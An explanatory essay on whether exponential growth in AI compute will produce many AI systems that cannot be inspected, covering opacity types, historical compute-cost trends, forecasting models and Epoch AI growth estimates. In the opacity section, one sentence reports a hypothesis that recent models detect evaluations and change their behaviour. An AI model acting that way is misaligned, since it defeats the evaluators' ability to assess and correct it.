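# Exponential growth in computing and the spread of opaque AI systems

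## What is the argument from growing computing power to more opaque AI?

Building most current artificial intelligence (AI) systems takes a very large amount of arithmetic. A developer feeds data to a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and a computer adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are good enough to use. Nobody writes the weights by hand or can simply read them to learn why the network gives one answer rather than another. The computing power used to build such systems, called compute, has grown exponentially for decades. Some writers on technology and policy conclude that there will soon be a great many AI systems that nobody can properly inspect, and that governments must prepare for them.

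Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. Compute grows exponentially.
2. AI systems therefore multiply quickly.
3. Most of these systems are hard to inspect.
4. The capacity to inspect them grows more slowly than their number.
5. Governments must therefore act early, or govern differently from how they usually do.

Each step can fail on its own. The first requires compute to keep growing for as long as the forecast runs, which past growth does not guarantee. Added compute increases the number of systems only if developers use it to build more of them, and they may prefer to build bigger ones. If the compute available for training grows tenfold and the average model takes ten times as much to train, the number of models stays the same. The claim that most systems are hard to inspect requires a way to count systems and a test for what counts as "hard".

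Comparing the growth of AI systems with that of inspection capacity requires a rate for each, but inspection capacity has no obvious unit. If, for illustration, the number of systems doubled every 9 months and the number of qualified inspectors every 24, then after six years there would be 256 times as many systems and 8 times as many inspectors, so each inspector would have 32 times as many systems to inspect. This matters only if every system needs its own inspection. If one inspection can cover a million identical copies, slow growth in the number of inspectors may be enough.

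The conclusion about what governments ought to do doesn't follow from the number of systems or inspectors alone. It also requires at least two other premises: that uninspected systems do enough harm to justify the burden of rules, and that early or unusual rules work better than ordinary ones made once the harms are known.

### Exponential growth and the measurement of compute

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. If it starts at N₀ and multiplies by g each year, then after t years it stands at N(t) = N₀ × gᵗ. The doubling time T is the period in which it doubles, so gᵀ = 2, which gives

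T = ln 2 / ln g.

For growth of 2.5 times a year, the doubling time T is 0.693 / 0.916, or 0.76 years, which is about 9 months. Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years, implies growth of only 1.41 times a year. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, quoted in Business Insider, illustrates how badly intuition handles exponential growth by pointing out that thirty steps of one get you to 30, while thirty doublings get you to about a billion.

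Researchers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a computer adding or multiplying two numbers, as the host explains in *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), an episode of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research. In *The Exponential Compute Ramp* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, writes that compute has grown a trillion-fold since then, from 10¹⁴ FLOP for early deep learning models to over 10²⁶ for the largest models of 2025. Spread evenly over fifteen years, that is a doubling every four and a half months. A single Nvidia B200 chip, running nonstop at the peak speed he gives for it (2,250 trillion operations a second), would need about 1,400 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, so developers split the work over many thousands of chips.

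AI developers spend compute on training, which produces a model, and on inference, which is running the finished model to get outputs. Training takes a large amount of compute before anyone can use the model, and inference takes more each time a user types a question. A shortage of training compute limits how many models of a given size developers can make, while a shortage of inference compute limits how much work existing models can do.

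### What counts as one AI system?

The number of AI systems depends on what one counts. A model is a trained network, stored as a file of weights. A derivative model is a modified version of that file, made, for example, by training it further on new data. An AI system, strictly speaking, is a model together with the software, data and settings through which people use it, so one model may be part of both a customer-service assistant and a programming tool. An instance is one running copy.

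The number of AIs depends on what is counted. In a hypothetical case, a company trains one model from scratch and publishes the weights, two thousand people make modified versions, ten thousand firms each build a product on the original or a modified version, and three million copies are typically running at once. That is one AI counting only models trained from scratch, 2,001 including derivatives, 10,000 counting products, or 3 million counting running copies. These counts also grow for different reasons. Another model from scratch requires a full training run, while another derivative may take very little compute, and another product takes mostly engineers and customers. The number of running copies depends most directly on the supply of chips, because each copy occupies hardware for as long as it runs. The number of organisations using AI is a separate count, since one firm may run dozens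 of systems.

Philosophers draw a similar distinction between a type and its tokens. For example, the word "the" is one type, and each printed occurrence of it is a token. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026), a post on an academic group blog, applies the distinction to large language models (LLMs), the text-producing models behind chatbots. A user deals with a token, or instance, of the model. Findings about the weights carry over to every instance of the same model, which saves an inspector some work, but an instance's behaviour also depends on the instructions, tools and data that its operator has supplied.

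Actual counts usually cover one of these quantities in one part of the economy. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised over 1,250 medical devices with AI by early 2025, 76% of them in radiology. This count of systems fits poorly with the claim that most systems are hard to inspect, because the majority are narrow programs whose performance, in Rost's judgement, the agency's reviewers can still assess.

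### Technical opacity and secrecy

Jenna Burrell's 2016 article, the starting point for much of the later literature, distinguished three reasons a system may be hard to inspect. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a study of machine learning in medicine, describes them. The first is *intentional concealment*, where developers keep a system's components from outsiders. The second is *technical illiteracy*, where the person inspecting the system lacks the training to understand it. The third, *cognitive mismatch*, is the hardest to remedy. The system works by mathematical optimisation over a very large number of variables, which does not correspond to how people reason and attach meanings to things.

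The legal scholar Simon Chesterman distinguishes similar types of opacity in *Through A Glass, Darkly* (2020 working paper, published in a journal in 2021), calling them proprietary, complex and natural. He focuses on remedies. A court can order a company to hand over proprietary information. Experts can explain a complex system, even one that many people have added to over the years. For natural opacity, which he finds in some deep learning methods (those that train neural networks with many layers), he sees three options: new forms of "explanation", acceptance that some machine decisions will have none, or a rule that a machine should not make the decision at all.

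Two of Chesterman's cases mark the ends of the range. In Wisconsin, a judge cited a risk score from a program called COMPAS when sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison. The company behind COMPAS keeps its scoring method secret, and neither Loomis nor his lawyer could see how the program calculated the score. Yet the method is ordinary statistics, and as Rost notes, any reviewer with statistical training could assess it if given access. In contrast, the programmers of AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, could not explain how it came up with its strategies. Ordering them to disclose everything they knew would not have produced an explanation.

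COMPAS is a case of secrecy, in which the developer knows something and does not disclose it. AlphaGo is a case of technical opacity, in which nobody, including the developer, can explain how the model reaches its outputs. A system can have either problem or both. Publishing a model's weights removes one secret but does not make the weights easier to understand, and a company that keeps its weights private may also be withholding test results that it understands well. Legislation can end secrecy fairly directly, but it cannot make a neural network understandable. That requires interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings.

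The need for experts fits neither label, and it matters more to the five-step argument than either label suggests. Having to call in a specialist is an inconvenience when there are only a few systems to examine, but with very many systems there could be too few specialists to examine them all, even if each system could in principle be explained.

Later work classifies opacity differently. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) distinguishes "shallow" opacity, which concerns power structures, from "standard" opacity, which concerns processing method, and adds "deep" opacity, which concerns informational content and whether a result holds up under new methods or additional data. Rost argues that opacity changes in kind as systems grow more capable, because recent models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour. When they do, even full access to weights and training logs does not resolve the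 opacity. He offers this as a hypothesis based on six cases that he rated alone.

### Who has argued this way

No major statement of the argument contains all five steps as listed. The best-known source for the premise about compute is *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), in which Kurzweil complains that people expect the future to resemble the present because they overlook exponential trends. A later appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), derives exponential growth mathematically. Let V be the speed of computation and W the stock of knowledge relevant to building computers. Kurzweil assumes that speed is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁W, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to speed, dW/dt = c₂V. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, whose solution is W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), so knowledge and computing speed both grow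 exponentially.

The algebra is correct, but exponential growth is built into the assumptions. If useful knowledge became harder to find as it accumulated, c₂ would fall and growth would slow. The derivation supports only the first step of the argument, because it doesn't cover how many AI systems there will be or whether anyone can inspect them.

The demand for inspection arises separately, from a hypothetical case in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). A bank uses machine learning to recommend mortgage applications for approval. The algorithm never sees the applicants' race, yet approvals of black applicants keep falling, and in a test with ten equally qualified applicants, it accepts the white ones and rejects the black ones. If the bank used a complicated neural network, finding out why may be nearly impossible. If it used a decision tree, an auditor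 might discover that the algorithm was drawing on home addresses in poor districts. Bostrom and Yudkowsky therefore want algorithms to be "transparent to inspection" as well as powerful.

They assert that some systems are hard to inspect and that AI plays a growing role in society, but they don't appeal to exponential growth, and they address developers more than governments. Their example also gives slightly less reason for pessimism than people draw from it. The ten test applications revealed the discrimination without anyone inspecting the algorithm, and opacity only prevented people from explaining why it discriminated.

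*Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a trade-off that could connect compute to opacity. Many of AI's most powerful methods, including neural networks, are also among its least transparent, while decision trees and linear models are easy to interpret but usually predict less well. If cheap compute makes the powerful methods affordable, more developers will choose them. This would connect the first step of the argument to the third even if the number of systems did not increase.

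Bill Hibbard (2015), in *AI Development Should Be More Transparent*, worried mainly about secrecy. He wrote that large internet companies were already using AI to analyse and influence millions of people, and that competition would push them to keep the work confidential. Five months later, in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) rejected the idea that AI systems would multiply. He expected the first human-level AI to need resources that only a few institutions possess, and a world "shaped by a few large AIs" to follow. He also thought governments could detect secret projects by their resource use. Hibbard thus shares the call for public action but denies that oversight must fall behind.

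The political scientist Ian Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) come closest to making the whole argument in *The AI power paradox*. They write that the compute used to train the most powerful models has grown tenfold every year for a decade, and they expect models to spread everywhere. As evidence of this spread, they note that Meta's Llama-1 leaked onto the internet within days of its release, and that three years after GPT-3, open-source teams had matched it with models less than one-sixtieth of its size.

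This mechanism has little to do with growing compute, though. On their account, models spread because a given level of performance needs less and less compute and because files cost almost nothing to copy. The second step could therefore be true even if the first failed. It also depends on how companies choose to release their models. In 80,000 Hours' *Mustafa Suleyman getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, Suleyman predicts a "rapid proliferation of power" if developers keep open-sourcing every new generation of frontier models, the most capable ones.

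Bremmer and Suleyman are less pessimistic than the five steps require. The opacity they describe comes largely from companies that guard their algorithms and "alone understand (most of) what they are creating". Lawmaking lags behind, and the EU's earlier digital rules took a decade or more. They want regulators to have an audit system with direct access to the core technologies, which makes sense only if an auditor with access would learn something. They would also require developers to prove safety and would add three international regimes: a scientific panel modelled on the climate panel, an arrangement between the United States and China to slow proliferation, and a stability board with the authority to have dangerous models taken down.

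Other sources connect the middle steps of the argument without a premise about computing power. *Data Privacy, Human Rights, and Algorithmic Opacity*, an article in the *California Law Review*, links a "wild proliferation of AI systems" to technical complexity and trade secrets that hinder oversight. United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* attributes the difficulty to the volume of decisions, because ordinary routes of appeal mean little when even one biased algorithm processes millions of decisions a day.

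The exponential premise can also lead to the opposite policy. *Wrangling with Explosive AI Growth*, a February 2026 essay in the Harvard Kennedy School's student journal, HKS Student Policy Review, starts from the premise that AI advances along exponential curves faster than institutions can adapt. It notes that bots make up half of internet traffic and suggests that activity among cooperating bots could grow factorially, as n!. That is an overstatement, because ten bots can form only 45 pairs, and 10!, about 3.6 million, is the number of orders in which they could be lined up, not the number of messages they send. Traffic also doesn't measure the number of AI systems, and the bots counted include those that run search engines and automated trading.

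The essay contains no argument about opacity, and its author expects exponential growth in computing to level off as power, chips and data run short. The author advises policymakers to avoid "onerous anti-growth regulations" and to treat AI the way the aviation industry came to treat aircraft, with redundancy, continuous monitoring and independent human review where errors would have serious consequences.

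## How steadily has computing grown, and how far can such trends be trusted?

People who expect computing power to keep growing exponentially usually appeal to Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild and later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's work, in a given area of chip had doubled every year since the invention of the integrated circuit. Ten years later he thought the pace had slowed, though accounts differ on how much. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) gives his revised forecast as a doubling every 18 months, while *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021) puts it near two years. The difference matters because, over a decade, an 18-month doubling multiplies the number of transistors by about 100 and a two-year doubling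 by 32.

People also apply Moore's law too broadly. It describes how many components fit on a chip, but buyers care about how much calculation they get per dollar. Other researchers have measured calculation per dollar directly, and over a much longer period.

### The cost of computation since 1850

Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, compared 253 ways of computing, from pencil and paper to the personal computers of 2006. He measured the computing power of each in computations per second, relative to a person working by hand who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80. He then calculated what each cost to own and run per unit of computing power. Between 1850 and 2006, computing power grew by a factor of about 2 trillion, and its inflation-adjusted cost per unit fell by a factor of about 7 trillion.

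No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern PC, so Nordhaus linked several: addition time for the early devices, then formulas that also include memory and word length, then suites of benchmark programs. An index built this way could drift over a century, so he checked it by having a 1.7 GHz Dell computer do 100 billion multiplications, which took 60 seconds, and a trillion additions, which took 315 seconds. By this measure, the Dell was 470 billion times as powerful as a person with a pencil, close to the linked index's figure of 410 billion. The figures before 1945 are much less reliable, and estimates for the same early machine can differ threefold.

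The growth was far from steady. Using a statistical test, Nordhaus found a break in the trend at about 1944. Before then, the cost of computation fell by less than 1% a year. His estimates for the period after the break convert to the following rates.

| Period | Time for the cost to halve | Fall in cost over ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 years | 91-fold |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 years | 70-fold |
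| 1965–1975 | 1.9 years | 38-fold |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 years | 9-fold |
| 1985–1995 | 0.9 years | 1,700-fold |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 years | 440-fold |

Only the accelerations of 1945 and 1985 are statistically clear. The slowdown after 1975 is borderline, and Nordhaus could not determine when the slow period began or what caused it. Still, anyone in 1985 who extended the previous decade's trend would have underestimated the next decade's progress by a factor of nearly 200.

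In his Turing Award lecture, *What Next?*, the computer scientist Jim Gray (1999) divided the same history into three eras. He multiplied a machine's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, then divided the result by the price of the system over three years. This ratio of performance to price doubled every 7 years from 1890 to 1960, every 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985, and every year after that.

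Gray's eras agree surprisingly well with Nordhaus's decades, though they look different. Averaging Nordhaus's rates over Gray's periods gives doubling times of 7.0, 2.1 and 1.0 years. The 7-year figure averages half a century of near-stagnation with 15 years of very fast growth, so it probably doesn't describe any actual year. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both men drew on the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec. Gray attributed the yearly doubling since 1985 to hardware improving by 60% a year and software by 40%. At that rate, hardware alone would have doubled about every 18 months.

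None of these series measures how much computing exists. Gray treated Moore's law as if it did when he inferred that the next 18 months would bring as much new processing as all the processors ever built. That inference holds for anything whose output doubles every 18 months, but Moore's law describes what a chip contains, not how many chips the industry makes. Total computing power depends on how much people spend as well as on what a dollar buys, so it can grow much faster than price-performance while spending rises.

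### Dennard scaling and the energy cost of computing

For decades, shrinking transistors made them faster and reduced the power they needed. The engineer Robert Dennard worked out why in the 1970s. The power a switching transistor uses is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it moves per volt), V is its voltage and f is how often it switches. If engineers shrink a transistor to 70% of its former length and width, it takes up about half the area. Its capacitance and voltage also drop to about 70%, and it can switch about 1.43 times as fast. It then uses 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43, or about half, of its former power. The same chip can therefore hold twice as many transistors, each of them faster, without getting hotter.

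This regularity, Dennard scaling, depended on lowering the voltage with every generation. At very low voltages, transistors leak current even when switched off, so manufacturers eventually could not lower the voltage in step with the size. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, date the end of Dennard scaling to around 2004. Transistors kept shrinking, but clock speeds stalled because of heat. Manufacturers instead put several processing cores on each chip, which helps with work that splits into parallel pieces but does much less for a single long task.

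The energy efficiency of computers, meaning the number of computations they perform per kilowatt-hour, has grown more slowly since about 2000. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey found that efficiency at full load doubled every 1.57 years until then, a trend now known as Koomey's law, and every 2.6 years afterwards. In his rounded figures, the gain per decade fell from 100-fold to 16-fold. (The unrounded doubling times give 83 and 14.) At the earlier rate, a data centre that replaced its machines over ten years could do about 100 times as much computing with the same supply of electricity. At the later rate, it would need about six times as much electricity to achieve the same increase.

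The fall in prices slowed too. Coyle and Hampton extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 for central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in most computers, by matching benchmark scores to the chips' launch prices. Averaged over four benchmarks, the cost of CPU computation halved every 1.5 years between 2000 and 2005, every 3.4 years over the following decade, and only every 21 years between 2015 and 2022. The last figure is strongly affected by one benchmark, which tests how fast a machine completes a single floating-point task. The cost rose on that benchmark, and Coyle and Hampton suspect that demand from AI and other heavy computing was part of the reason. The other three benchmarks together imply a halving time of just under 8 years, still several times slower than at the start of the century.

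### How good are forecasts from past trends?

The rate has changed before, so a forecaster will want to know how wrong an extrapolation is likely to be. To estimate this, Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, took cost records for 53 technologies, ranging from transistors to beer. For each past year, they predicted later costs using only the data available by then.

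Their model works with y, the natural logarithm of a technology's cost. Each year y changes by a fixed amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock n:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t).

If the technology is improving, μ is negative. K is the standard deviation of the shocks, which measures their typical size. This model is a random walk with drift, so the effect of a bad year on cost is permanent, and the next forecast starts from the current cost. The usual method instead fits a straight line through the logarithms and assumes that the cost will return to that line after a bad year.

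To forecast τ years ahead, take today's y and add τ times the estimated drift. The forecast can go wrong because the forecaster has misjudged the drift, and because new shocks pile up in the meantime. If the shocks are independent and the estimate rests on m past yearly changes, the variance of the error is approximately

K² × (τ + τ²/m).

The τ term comes from the accumulating shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from error in estimating the drift. The second term grows with the square of the horizon, so it dominates long forecasts made from short records. For a forecast ten years ahead from five years of data, the bracket is 10 + 20, so two-thirds of the variance comes from error in the drift estimate. With 37 years of data, the bracket is 10 + 2.7, and that share falls to about a fifth.

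Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. The errors grew with the horizon in about the way the formula predicts, but their mean square was about twice as large. The likely reason is that shocks come in runs, so that a good year tends to precede another good year. They added a parameter θ for this and set it to 0.63, the value that best matched the errors. The variance becomes K² × A/(1 + θ²), where

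A = −2θ + (1 + 2(m−1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m).

For example, they estimate a drift of −0.50 for transistors, which means that the cost fell by about 39% in a typical year. K is 0.24, and the record covers 37 yearly changes. Ten years ahead, the central forecast is a change in y of −5, which is a 148-fold fall in cost. A is 32.1, so the standard deviation of the error is 0.24 × √(32.1/1.397), or 1.15. Two standard deviations are 2.3, which is a factor of 10 in either direction because y is a logarithm. The 95% range for the fall in cost is therefore from 15-fold to about 1,500-fold.

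That is a very wide range for one of the most regular trends in the history of technology. Cost would halve every 2.6 years at the bottom of the range and every 11 months at the top. Nordhaus's series measures something different, the cost of computation, but its slowest and fastest post-war decades (9-fold and 1,700-fold) fall just outside the range. For DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, the same calculation gives a central forecast of 90-fold and a range from 2-fold to about 3,500-fold. Fast-improving technologies generally have larger shocks, which makes computing harder to forecast.

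The direction of change is much easier to predict than its size. Even the low end of the range for transistors is a large improvement. Solar panels improve more slowly, but Farmer and Lafond estimated only about a 5% chance that their prices in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013.

The method may look a little better in this test than it would in use. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to exclude nuclear power. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress also tended to be somewhat slower than forecast, although few of the records are long enough to test this well.

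### Does progress depend on time or on production?

In the general form of Moore's law, costs depend on time, falling by a certain percentage each year. In 1936, after studying the cost of building aircraft, Theodore Wright proposed that costs depend instead on how many units manufacturers have made so far. His formula is cost = B × x^(−w), where x is cumulative production, B is a constant and w measures how fast an industry learns. If w is 0.32, every doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20%.

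*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared Wright's law, Moore's law and several others on 62 technologies, again by using earlier data to predict later results that were already known. Wright's law was the most accurate, with Moore's law close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one law made a large error, the other usually made a similar error in the same direction.

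The explanation is that production also tends to grow exponentially. Suppose cost falls as e^(−at) and cumulative production x grows as e^(gt), where a and g are constants. Writing time in terms of production and substituting it into the first expression gives a cost proportional to x^(−a/g), which is Wright's law with w = a/g. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979, and Nagy and colleagues found that their measured values of w were close to those his formula predicts.

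So the past record can barely distinguish the two laws, but their predictions differ if production stops growing exponentially. If chip makers ran short of customers or electricity, Moore's law predicts that costs would keep falling at the same rate, while Wright's law predicts that progress would slow along with production. Nagy and colleagues had too few such cases to test which is right. I would not rely on Moore's law here, and neither would they, because they expect it to do significantly worse than Wright's law over long periods.

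### S-curves and successor technologies

The standard objection to all such extrapolation is that nothing grows exponentially forever. Gray, who was optimistic about computing, made the point with the bacterium *E. coli*, which doubles every 20 minutes until something stops it. Growth towards a limit usually follows an S-curve, which starts slowly, is steepest halfway up and then flattens. The common mathematical form is the logistic curve,

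x(t) = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))),

where L is the ceiling, t₀ the moment at which growth reaches half of it, and r the initial growth rate. Long before t₀, this is almost exactly an exponential, so early data can't reveal where the ceiling is. The growth rate at any moment is r × (1 − x/L). A technology at a tenth of its ceiling is therefore still growing at 90% of its original rate, although it has barely more than three doublings left.

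Kurzweil and others reply that when one technology flattens out, another takes over, and that many S-curves combine into the exponential. Computing has in fact moved from mechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and microprocessors.

Burg and Ausubel tested both ideas on the densest chip that Fairchild or Intel offered in each year from 1959 to 2013. They first reproduced Moore's law, with the number of transistors per chip doubling every 14 months at first and later every 25 months. But the area of the chips also doubled every 8.3 years. The number of transistors per square millimetre, a better measure of miniaturisation, doubled every 17 months at first and later every 33 months.

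Burg and Ausubel then compared exponential growth with S-curves. Two successive S-curves fitted the density data better than an exponential whose rate changes once, and six fitted better still, even after a statistical penalty for the extra parameters. In a typical wave, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then barely changed for at least three. They tentatively link the waves to particular inventions, such as silicon gates around 1971 and a new way of printing circuits with ultraviolet lasers in the 1990s.

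This partly supports both sides, since individual technologies did run into limits and successors did arrive, five times in a row. But the evidence comes from one line of manufacturers and ends in 2013, and a model with six waves can fit a bumpy record closely whether or not a seventh is coming.

Graphics processing units (GPUs) are a more recent test. These chips, originally designed for video, do many calculations in parallel, and AI developers began using them around 2010, after improvement in CPUs had begun to slow. Coyle and Hampton's estimates imply that the cost of GPU computation halved every 2.1 years from 2006 to 2015 and every 3.7 years from 2015 to 2022. So a successor did take over, but it improved more slowly than CPUs had at the start of the century, and its improvement has since slowed too.

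How much this matters for computing as a whole depends on how much of the work GPUs do. The overall cost of computation halved about every 16 years after 2015 if their share had reached only 5% by 2022, and every 3.6 years if it had reached 50%. The working paper dates the slowdown to the mid-2010s, while the journal version, *21st century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023), dates it to 2010. Both deny that it began earlier, but in the working paper's estimates, costs fall about half as fast after 2005, whichever share one assumes for GPUs.

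Outside computing, often no new technology takes over when an old one stops improving. Farmer and Lafond note that the price of coal has fluctuated for 150 years without a long-term trend, and that nuclear electricity became two or three times as expensive. The reply to the S-curve objection describes computing so far, but no general law of technology guarantees that the pattern will continue.

Successors also cost more to develop. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues (2020) estimated the research effort behind Moore's law by dividing the industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers. By the 2010s, it took more than 18 times as many researchers to keep chip density doubling as it had in the early 1970s, so the research effort doubled about every ten years. In Kurzweil's derivation, a given amount of computing always yields new knowledge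 at the same rate, but in the chip industry each researcher's contribution to the growth rate shrank. Companies kept the trend going by hiring more researchers.

Burg and Ausubel expect money to matter at least as much as physics to future progress in computing. The ultimate physical limits on computation are many orders of magnitude beyond what manufacturers can build today, but heat and the rising cost of each new generation of chips could stop progress long before those limits are reached. In a projection they call speculative, one or two more waves of miniaturisation could occur before transistor density levels off.

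## How fast is computing for AI growing now, and what could slow it?

Computing power for AI has grown much faster than the cost of computation has fallen, because developers also spend more every year. Most current estimates come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases of AI models, chips and data centres. Its estimates of growth vary widely because they measure different things.

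| What is growing | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train a frontier language model | 5× | 5.2 months | since 2020 |
| Capacity of AI chips sold each quarter (January 2026 estimate) | 3.3× | 7 months | since 2022 |
| Capacity of AI chips sold each quarter (October 2026 estimate) | 2.5× | 9 months | since 2024 |
| Capacity of the largest single data centre | 3.3× | 7 months | since August 2024 |
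| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.7 years | since 2023 |

### Training compute

*Trends in AI*, an Epoch AI dashboard updated in November 2026, gives its fastest growth rate for the training compute of language models that ranked among the five largest by that measure when they came out. The 90% confidence interval is a factor of 4 to 6 per year. This rate tracks the size of the largest training runs, not the number of runs.

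The growth rate depends on which models are included. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI found that computing grew 4.1 times a year for all notable models since 2010, but 9.5 times a year for notable language models since 2017. Language models started small and caught up with the largest AI systems of other kinds around 2020. After that, computing for the ten largest language models grew about 5 times a year (interval 3.1 to 7.3). Two Go-playing programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, used so much computing to simulate games that including them lowers the estimate for all frontier models since 2018 from 4.2 to 3.3 times a year.

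As a check, the same analysis extrapolated from GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020. Growth of 4 to 5 times a year from there gives between 1 and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023. GPT-4, released that month, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The match is less impressive than it looks, because the growth rate was based partly on models released after GPT-3. Using only earlier data, the analysts would have had to choose between rates of about 3 and 7 times a year, which over three years give increases of 27-fold and 343-fold.

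The rate also describes the years up to 2025 better than it describes 2026, because companies have published few compute figures for their latest models. The largest known training run is still that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Chips sold and chips in use

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* adds up chips of different types by converting them into H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

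In January 2026, Epoch AI reported that total computing capacity had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. In October, it reported that newly added capacity had grown 2.5 times a year since 2024. Despite the January headline, both figures measure growth in the capacity added each quarter, not in all the chips in existence. The January estimate is a trend line through the capacity sold each quarter, and it is higher mainly because it includes 2023, when quarterly sales grew about sixfold in the rush that followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

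A stock and a flow can still grow at different rates. If the flow grows at a constant rate for long enough, the stock eventually grows at the same rate. When growth in the flow slows, growth in the stock slows later. The totals below, in millions of H100-equivalents, are sums of the quarterly estimates published in January, with Epoch's later estimates used for 2025.

| Year | Sold during the year | Growth in sales | Total sold since the start of 2022 | Growth in total |
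|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.28 | – | 0.28 | – |
| 2023 | 1.3 | 4.6× | 1.6 | 5.6× |
| 2024 | 5.3 | 4.1× | 6.9 | 4.4× |
| 2025 | about 14 | 2.7× | about 21 | 3× |

If sales of AI chips, measured in computing power, grow 2.5 times in 2026 and again in 2027, the total stock of computing power will grow about 2.7 times in 2026 and 2.6 times in 2027. If sales instead stay at their 2025 level, the stock will still grow by two-thirds in 2026. The stock can therefore keep growing for years after sales level off.

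These totals leave out chips sold before 2022, which exaggerates the early growth of the stock. They also include chips that owners have retired and chips that aren't running yet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) rounds the total at the end of 2025 to 20 million and estimates that 12 to 16 million were in operation, depending on how long installation takes.

Sales growth clearly slowed after 2023, but it is much less clear whether it is still slowing. Epoch AI found some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but the evidence was not statistically significant and could easily be noise. The apparent slowdown could also reflect a lull between generations of chips, because Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

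The January data give another reason to doubt a continuing slowdown. They cover only Nvidia and Google before 2024, then add other makers all at once. Epoch AI estimates that those makers accounted for less than 10% of production in early 2024, but in its own table they account for about 25% of the capacity sold that quarter. Some of the apparent growth into 2024 therefore comes from better coverage. Nvidia and Google alone sold 2.6 times as much capacity in the third quarter of 2024 as a year earlier, and in the third quarter of 2025 they sold 3.1 times as much as in the same quarter of 2024. This suggests that most of the slowdown had happened by 2024.

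Newer figures fit this. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that compute capacity grew 2.6 times in the year before November 2026. It also reports that the Google AI chips (TPUs) shipped by the chip company Broadcom in the third quarter of 2026 had twice the total computing power of those shipped in the second. The number of chips rose by only about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful chips. The Broadcom figures cover one supplier in one quarter, and shipments are always uneven when a new model comes out.

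### How much of the growth comes from spending?

The compute used in a training run is the number of chips, times the peak speed of each chip, times the length of the run, times the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve. Epoch AI estimated that the number of chips used to train frontier models has multiplied by 1.69 a year since 2018, the peak speed of each chip by 1.41 and the length of runs by 1.53.

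Multiplying these growth rates together gives 3.6 times a year, less than the 4.2 times Epoch found by measuring training compute directly. The two figures differ because data on each factor cover a different set of models. For models with data on all three factors, the product grows 4.3 times a year. The fraction of peak speed achieved also seems to have grown, by about 1.1 times a year, but that figure is based on only 22 models.

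Because the factors multiply, their shares of the growth depend on their logarithms. On that basis more chips account for about 41% of the growth in the three factors, longer runs for 33% and faster chips for 27%. More chips and longer runs both cost money, since a developer has to pay for hardware for as long as a run occupies it. Faster chips cost more too, so it is clearer to divide growth in compute into growth in spending and growth in what a dollar buys:

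growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar.

The current dashboard shows training compute growing by a factor of 5 a year and the cost of training by 3.5, which implies that compute per dollar grows by a factor of 1.43 (5 / 3.5). For chip sales, it shows capacity growing by a factor of 2.5 a year and performance per dollar by 1.49, which implies that spending grows by a factor of 1.68 (2.5 / 1.49).

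| | Growth in compute | Growth in spending | Growth in compute per dollar | Share of growth due to spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier language model | 5× | 3.5× | 1.43× | 78% |
| All AI chips sold | 2.5× | 1.68× | 1.49× | 56% |

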